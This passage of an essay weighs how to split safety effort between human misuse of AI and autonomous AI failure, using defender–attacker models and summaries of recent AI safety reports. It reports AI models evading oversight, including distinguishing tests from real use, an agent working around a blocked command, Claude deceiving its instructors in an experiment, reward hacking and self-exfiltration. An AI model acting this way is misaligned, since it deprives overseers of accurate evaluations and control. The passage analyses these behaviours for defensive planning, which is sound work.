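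| Spending on the two stores | Expected loss from the random hazard | Loss from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1.75 | 15.6 | 78 |
| 1.35 and 0.65 | 26 | 26 |

Each plan here is best against its own hazard. Preparing for an attacker when the hazard is random raises the loss by two thirds, but preparing for a random hazard when there is an attacker triples it.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved a more general version of this problem in *Nature plays with dice*. They assumed that each extra dollar at a site does as much good as the one before. The best policy against chance is then to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

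Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, also let the attacker choose how hard to try. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a burglar would gain 100 from a warehouse, and his chance of getting in is his effort, *a*, divided by the sum of his effort and the strength of the lock, *k*. He chooses the effort that gives him the largest value of:

*100 × a / (a + k) − a*

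The solution is *a = 10√k − k*, which gives these results:

| Strength of the lock | Burglar's effort | Chance that he gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When an owner replaces a lock of strength 1 with one of strength 4, the burglar tries harder, so his chance of success falls only to 80 percent. It would have fallen to 69 percent if his effort had stayed at 9. When an owner goes from strength 25 to 64, the burglar tries less hard, so his chance falls further than it would have if his effort had stayed the same. Zhuang and Bier prove that both reactions are possible in their model, and they conclude that a defender needs good intelligence about how an attacker is likely to respond.

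An attacker with many targets can also move to the ones with weaker defences. In one of Zhuang and Bier's numerical examples, a defender with a single target spends all her money protecting it from terrorists rather than natural disasters. When they add a second target that the terrorists want much more, she protects the first only from natural disasters and the second only from terrorists.

They infer that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasise terrorism so strongly over natural disasters. Their criticism applies to fortifying large numbers of targets, not to measures such as intelligence and border security, which don't depend on guessing the target. Their model assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other, and they offer it for general lessons rather than for setting budgets. Still, it counts against a common argument for putting malicious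 people first. An enemy's ability to look for weak points makes him more frightening than a storm, but it can also make each additional dollar spent against him less useful.

Adaptation also makes probabilities harder to interpret. *Assessing strategic risk* explains that offering someone a bet on a natural event can reveal how likely they think it is, but offering a bet on an opponent's choice changes the game. A guard who will win money if thieves choose the east door has a reason to leave it unlocked, and thieves who know about the bet have a reason to expect that. Rios and Rios Insua describe a related dispute among risk analysts. Some defend using conventional methods for terrorism, while critics object to treating terrorists' actions like random accidents. Forecasts of AI catastrophes raise the same problem, since a 5 percent chance of an attack is partly a prediction about how well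 people will defend against it.

### Which model fits an AI system

Malicious people are usually strategic hazards, though some are too disturbed to plan well. Indifferent people may or may not be strategic. A guard rail works on a drunk driver much as it does on a car with failed brakes, because he doesn't look for a stretch of road without one. But a factory owner who doesn't care about the river may move his waste pipe when he learns where the inspectors take their samples. A defender therefore has to separate malice from indifference, even if the two may naturally belong together for moral purposes.

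A faulty AI system is usually a random hazard. If a program misreads one hospital scan in 10,000, a second check will catch many of the errors, and the program won't change its errors to get past that check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes such cases as mistakes. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should reduce mistakes drastically because they involve no adversary. The paper also says that severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. This is compatible with the view of the forecasters who thought errors in critical infrastructure were a leading route to disaster, because they were considering events with as few as 50 deaths.

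An AI system that plans is different because it can work around a safeguard without any malice. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut the cost of a data centre and blocks the command that switches off the backup power. An agent that only follows habits will try the command, fail and stop, but one that searches for any way to lower the cost may get another program to switch off the backup. Like the new lock, the block has then moved the danger somewhere else.

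Unlike storms, some current AI systems already respond to oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. A defender who relied on the test results would have put effort in the wrong place.

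How far this will go depends on how future systems make decisions, and LessWrong readers of Amodei's essay disagreed about that. One argued that a system shaped to ignore the usefulness of power would be weaker than one that wasn't, and that somebody could build the stronger one. Another replied that a programming agent might know that taking over the world would help it finish some software and still think only about the code, because training had shaped it to. Human experts often work this way too, relying more on trained habits than on calculating every consequence.

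The second reader is probably right about many present systems, but developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents that get past obstacles. The example of the two stores is a reason to prepare for an opponent while the matter is uncertain, because treating an opponent as chance was the more expensive mistake.

Adaptation doesn't require planning. Bacteria are as impersonal as an asteroid, yet they evolve resistance to antibiotics. Training can have a similar effect on AI. If developers penalise every lie that a monitor catches, they encourage honesty, but also lies that the monitor misses. An impersonal danger can therefore be strategic, just as a human danger like the drunk driver can behave like a random one.

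A planning AI system is in some ways easier to defend against than a human enemy, because developers can run it thousands of times, examine parts of its internal workings and retrain it. In other ways it is harder. Amodei observes that people vary enormously, while AI systems across the industry share training methods and may come from a few underlying models, so many could fail in the same way at once. A bank can usually count on most of its staff to stop a dishonest colleague, but it can't count on copies of one program to stop each other. Even so, for someone deciding where to put guards, a system that looks for ways around them is much more like a burglar than like lightning or any other impersonal force.

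### Comparing two programmes

Suppose misuse and an autonomous system could each kill 8 billion people, and two programmes cost the same. One would cut the risk from misuse by 0.1 percentage points, and the other would cut the risk from autonomous systems by 0.2 points. Suppose also that harm from human wrongdoing has a cause weight of 1.5. By the formula for the value of effort:

- misuse programme: 1.5 × 8 billion × 0.001 = 12 million
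- autonomous-system programme: 1 × 8 billion × 0.002 = 16 million

The programme against autonomous systems comes first because it reduces risk by twice as much as the misuse programme, while each death from misuse counts only 1.5 times as much as other deaths. The two programmes would rank equally if that weight rose to 2, or if it stayed at 1.5 and the misuse programme cut risk by about 0.133 points.

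More generally, the misuse programme comes first only if:

*cause weight > (loss from autonomous systems / loss from misuse) × (reduction in autonomous risk / reduction in misuse risk)*

If malice towards a harm can't be worse than the harm, a weight above 2 would be hard to defend for one killer's simple malice. But a human takeover may destroy twice as much as an AI takeover, in which case the break-even weight falls to 1 and a weight of 1.5 favours the misuse programme.

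The weight of 1 for deaths caused by autonomous systems may also be too low, since reckless developers may have helped cause the disaster. If their callousness raises the weight to 1.2, the misuse programme has to cut its risk by 0.16 points to break even, instead of 0.133.

The formula must count only the risk reduction that remains after attackers or AI systems have adapted. If a filter blocks the method behind 0.3 points of misuse risk, but two thirds of the attackers find another method, the filter reduces misuse risk by only 0.1 points. The same correction applies to a control on an AI system that can plan around it, but a reduction in simple errors may need no correction.

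These comparisons apply to the next unit of effort and are little help in dividing a whole budget. Suppose misuse and autonomous systems each pose a 5 percent risk, and spending *x* on either multiplies its risk by *e^(−x)*. Someone with a budget of 2 and no cause weight would spend 1 on each. With a weight of 1.5 for misuse, she would spend about 1.2 on misuse and 0.8 on autonomous systems. With a weight of 2, about a third of the money would still go to autonomous systems. If returns diminish like this, a moderate belief that malice makes harm worse justifies shifting some money towards misuse, but not leaving autonomous systems until later.

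### Safeguards that reduce both risks

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who can spend money on protection against terrorism only, natural disaster only, or both at once. The same choice arises with AI, and shared protection can be the best buy even when it is second best against each danger. Suppose a third programme at the same cost would cut misuse risk by 0.08 points and autonomous risk by 0.15 points, each less than the specialised programme would achieve. With a cause weight of 1.5 on misuse, the shared programme is worth 1.5 × 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.27, compared with 0.2 for the programme against autonomous systems and 0.15 for the one against misuse. The shared programme still comes first with a weight of 1.

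Computer security helps protect against both misuse and autonomous failure. A criminal who steals a model can remove its restrictions, and a misaligned system that copies itself to an outside computer escapes its developer's supervision. Strong limits on who and what can move the model's files help prevent both. But defenses that keep thieves out may not stop an AI agent that already has legitimate access.

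Evaluation also serves both purposes. A test of whether a model can break into a power station is useful whether the attacker might be a hacker or the model itself. Google DeepMind's paper begins its strategy for misuse by checking whether a model could do harm and adding protections if it could. Its strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight, because people can't infer what a system will try to do from what it can do. Testing for misuse is also somewhat easier, since a hostile user usually can't influence the test, but a misaligned system might, because it is the one being tested.

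Developers can monitor live use for both dangers. They find misuse mainly by looking at what customers ask for, but to find misalignment they have to look at what the system does, including when it is used inside the company, where there may be no suspicious customer. Amodei recommends monitoring internal as well as external use and publishing the problems found, so that other companies can look for the same ones.

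Slower release gives people time to find both kinds of fault. It is especially valuable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can't recall these models and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. But a delay can help a small group seize power if the company's executives keep using the model while everyone else waits.

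Some of the best shared safeguards have little to do with AI models. A laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus, whether the order comes from a terrorist, with or without AI, or from an AI system acting alone. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Better screening would be useful even if every forecast about AI turned out to be wrong, as would early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. However, Amodei warns that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to organise each part of the response.

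These measures resemble the all-hazards protection that Zhuang and Bier found more attractive as the number of targets grows. A defender who doesn't know which laboratory or computer an enemy will use can still limit the damage.

### Obedience and independence

Preventing misuse and preventing autonomous failure conflict most directly over how far a system should obey. A system that does whatever its user wants will help a poisoner, but one that decides for itself when to disobey has more of the independence that makes autonomous systems dangerous.

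Suppose an executive tells an AI agent to delete records that the police have asked for. An obedient agent deletes them. A second agent refuses and does nothing else. A third locks the executive out of the company's computers and sends the records to the police. The third might do the most good in this case, but if it has misunderstood the request, it has taken control of the company's computers from an innocent executive. The second agent prevents much of the misuse without acting on its own, so refusing needn't involve much independence.

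An AI could misjudge who is evil. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude was given training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived the people instructing it and undermined their orders, because it believed it should resist evil people. The same disposition might be welcome if a dictator were giving the orders. Amodei also worries that a model could take a moral idea to an extreme, for instance by deciding to exterminate humanity because people eat animals.

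Anthropic nevertheless mostly teaches Claude broad values instead of a long list of rules. Amodei argues that nobody can write a rule for every situation that millions of users might create, and he thinks training a model's character generalises better. This should help against a clever criminal whose request matches no rule, but it leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. These fixed rules give the model less discretion and are easier to check.

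Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the conflict isn't inevitable, and that some approaches to alignment needn't, in principle, increase the risk of misuse. To reduce misuse of well-aligned AI, they recommend systems that are harder to manipulate, methods of controlling AI from outside, and above all good governance.

Controls outside the model are promising because they don't rely on the model to judge its user. Anthropic runs a separate program, called a classifier, that detects and blocks material about biological weapons, so even if a user tricks the model, the classifier may stop the answer. A bank can likewise require two people to approve a large payment without relying on its computer to decide whether either is honest.

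Such controls work only where someone keeps them in place. One reader of Amodei's essay objected that it never mentions open models, and that nearly all of its defences against the most serious risks would fail if powerful ones were widely available. The objection is right about the classifier, which anyone running a downloaded model can leave out, but DNA screening and vaccines would still work.

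Overreacting to one danger can also worsen another. Amodei fears that a government frightened of terrorism with AI might build a surveillance state, and that developing AI slowly enough to make it safe might let authoritarian governments get ahead. The second worry is a reason to consider who gains from a delay, but safety work still matters, because a country that wins the race with a system it can't control still isn't protected.

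### Neglect and tractability

When effort has diminishing returns, the next unit usually does more good on a neglected risk. If *x* units of effort multiply a risk by *e^(−x)*, the first unit removes 63 percent of the original risk and the third removes only about 9 percent. A danger that gets little attention can therefore deserve priority even if it is somewhat smaller.

Counting money or staff wouldn't settle whether people neglect misuse or autonomous failure more, because so much of the work addresses both. A security engineer who keeps thieves away from a model may also be preventing its escape, so her salary could count toward either. It is more useful to ask who would do the work anyway.

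Many people outside AI companies have their own reasons to fight misuse. Banks lose money to fraud, and armies and police forces already exist to deal with violent people. Fewer outsiders have such reasons to work on the failures of autonomous systems. AI companies profit from making models follow instructions, since customers dislike a model that ignores them, but customers may never notice a rare tendency to deceive. This suggests that work on rare, well-hidden failures of autonomous systems is more likely to be neglected than work on everyday misuse.

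The market doesn't prevent severe misuse either. Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. A company that dropped such classifiers would save money, while the victims of an attack could be anywhere. Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping the classifiers although all would be better off if everyone kept them. He concludes that voluntary action won't be enough.

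How hard it is to counter misuse depends on the weapon. Amodei thinks defenders may be able to keep up with attackers in computer security if they invest enough, but he is more pessimistic about biology. He notes that people with the skill to release a plague, such as successful virologists, rarely want to, and that AI could give this skill to people who might want to, most of whom now lack it. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

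Safeguards on models could help a great deal against unskilled attackers, who most need a model's help, but they would do less against a skilled group that can manage without it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that few of the people who could misuse a model this way may ever try. He replies that this is flimsy protection, since even if the motive is very rare, someone who has it needs to succeed only once.

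Some failures of autonomous systems have been surprisingly easy to fix. When Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training tasks where cheating was possible, it cheated anyway and then began to behave badly in other ways, apparently because it had come to see itself as a bad person. When Anthropic instead told the model that it was welcome to exploit the flaws, because doing so would help the researchers understand the tasks, the cheating no longer led to the wider bad behaviour.

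That is encouraging evidence that research on misalignment can be effective without many resources. But Anthropic could fix this fault only because it had found it. Amodei worries that training probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. An additional researcher might therefore do more good by looking for unknown faults than by improving the fix for a known one.

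### How institutions divide the field

Most of the main schemes for classifying AI risks sort dangers by the response they require. None of the schemes ranks misuse above misalignment on the grounds that malice makes harm worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own decisions, come from widespread use of AI. An AI system that invents a medical fact and one that escapes human control therefore both count as malfunctions, although the first is a random hazard and the second might be a strategic one.

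Google DeepMind's paper divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouping dangers that call for similar remedies. Structural risks are a much larger category, and Google DeepMind expects many of them to need their own remedy. The paper's strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment, the two categories in which a defender may face a person or AI system that adapts to the defenses. Separating these two from the rest is the most useful division for allocating effort, because it groups AI systems that scheme with people who scheme and keeps both apart from systems that malfunction.

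The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists loss of control as a systemic risk alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In European law, unlike in the international report, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the cause.

AI companies often set thresholds for what a model can do instead of sorting dangers by who directs it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The same ability to hack could trigger its protections whether a criminal or the model itself was likely to use it. OpenAI put some dangers more specific to autonomous systems, such as copying themselves and undermining safeguards, in a second group for further research because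 they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because models might help people make weapons.

Companies have sometimes developed detailed safeguards against misuse first, probably in part because misuse is easier to measure. Researchers can compare how well novices do with and without a model's help, but they have no equally direct way to measure whether a model would betray them. A company that put all its effort into what it could measure could overlook serious dangers that are harder to measure.

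Amodei's essay covers autonomy risks first, then misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. He doesn't present this order as a ranking, and he recommends starting on both autonomy risks and destructive misuse by requiring companies to disclose what they find. Within misuse, he thinks people should probably worry substantially more about large, established actors who use AI to gain power than about individuals who use it to destroy.

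In a later essay, Amodei describes cyber risks as already present and believes that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious autonomy risks may come soon after. This order doesn't settle which work should start first, and neither does Aaronson's forecast that misuse will threaten humanity first.
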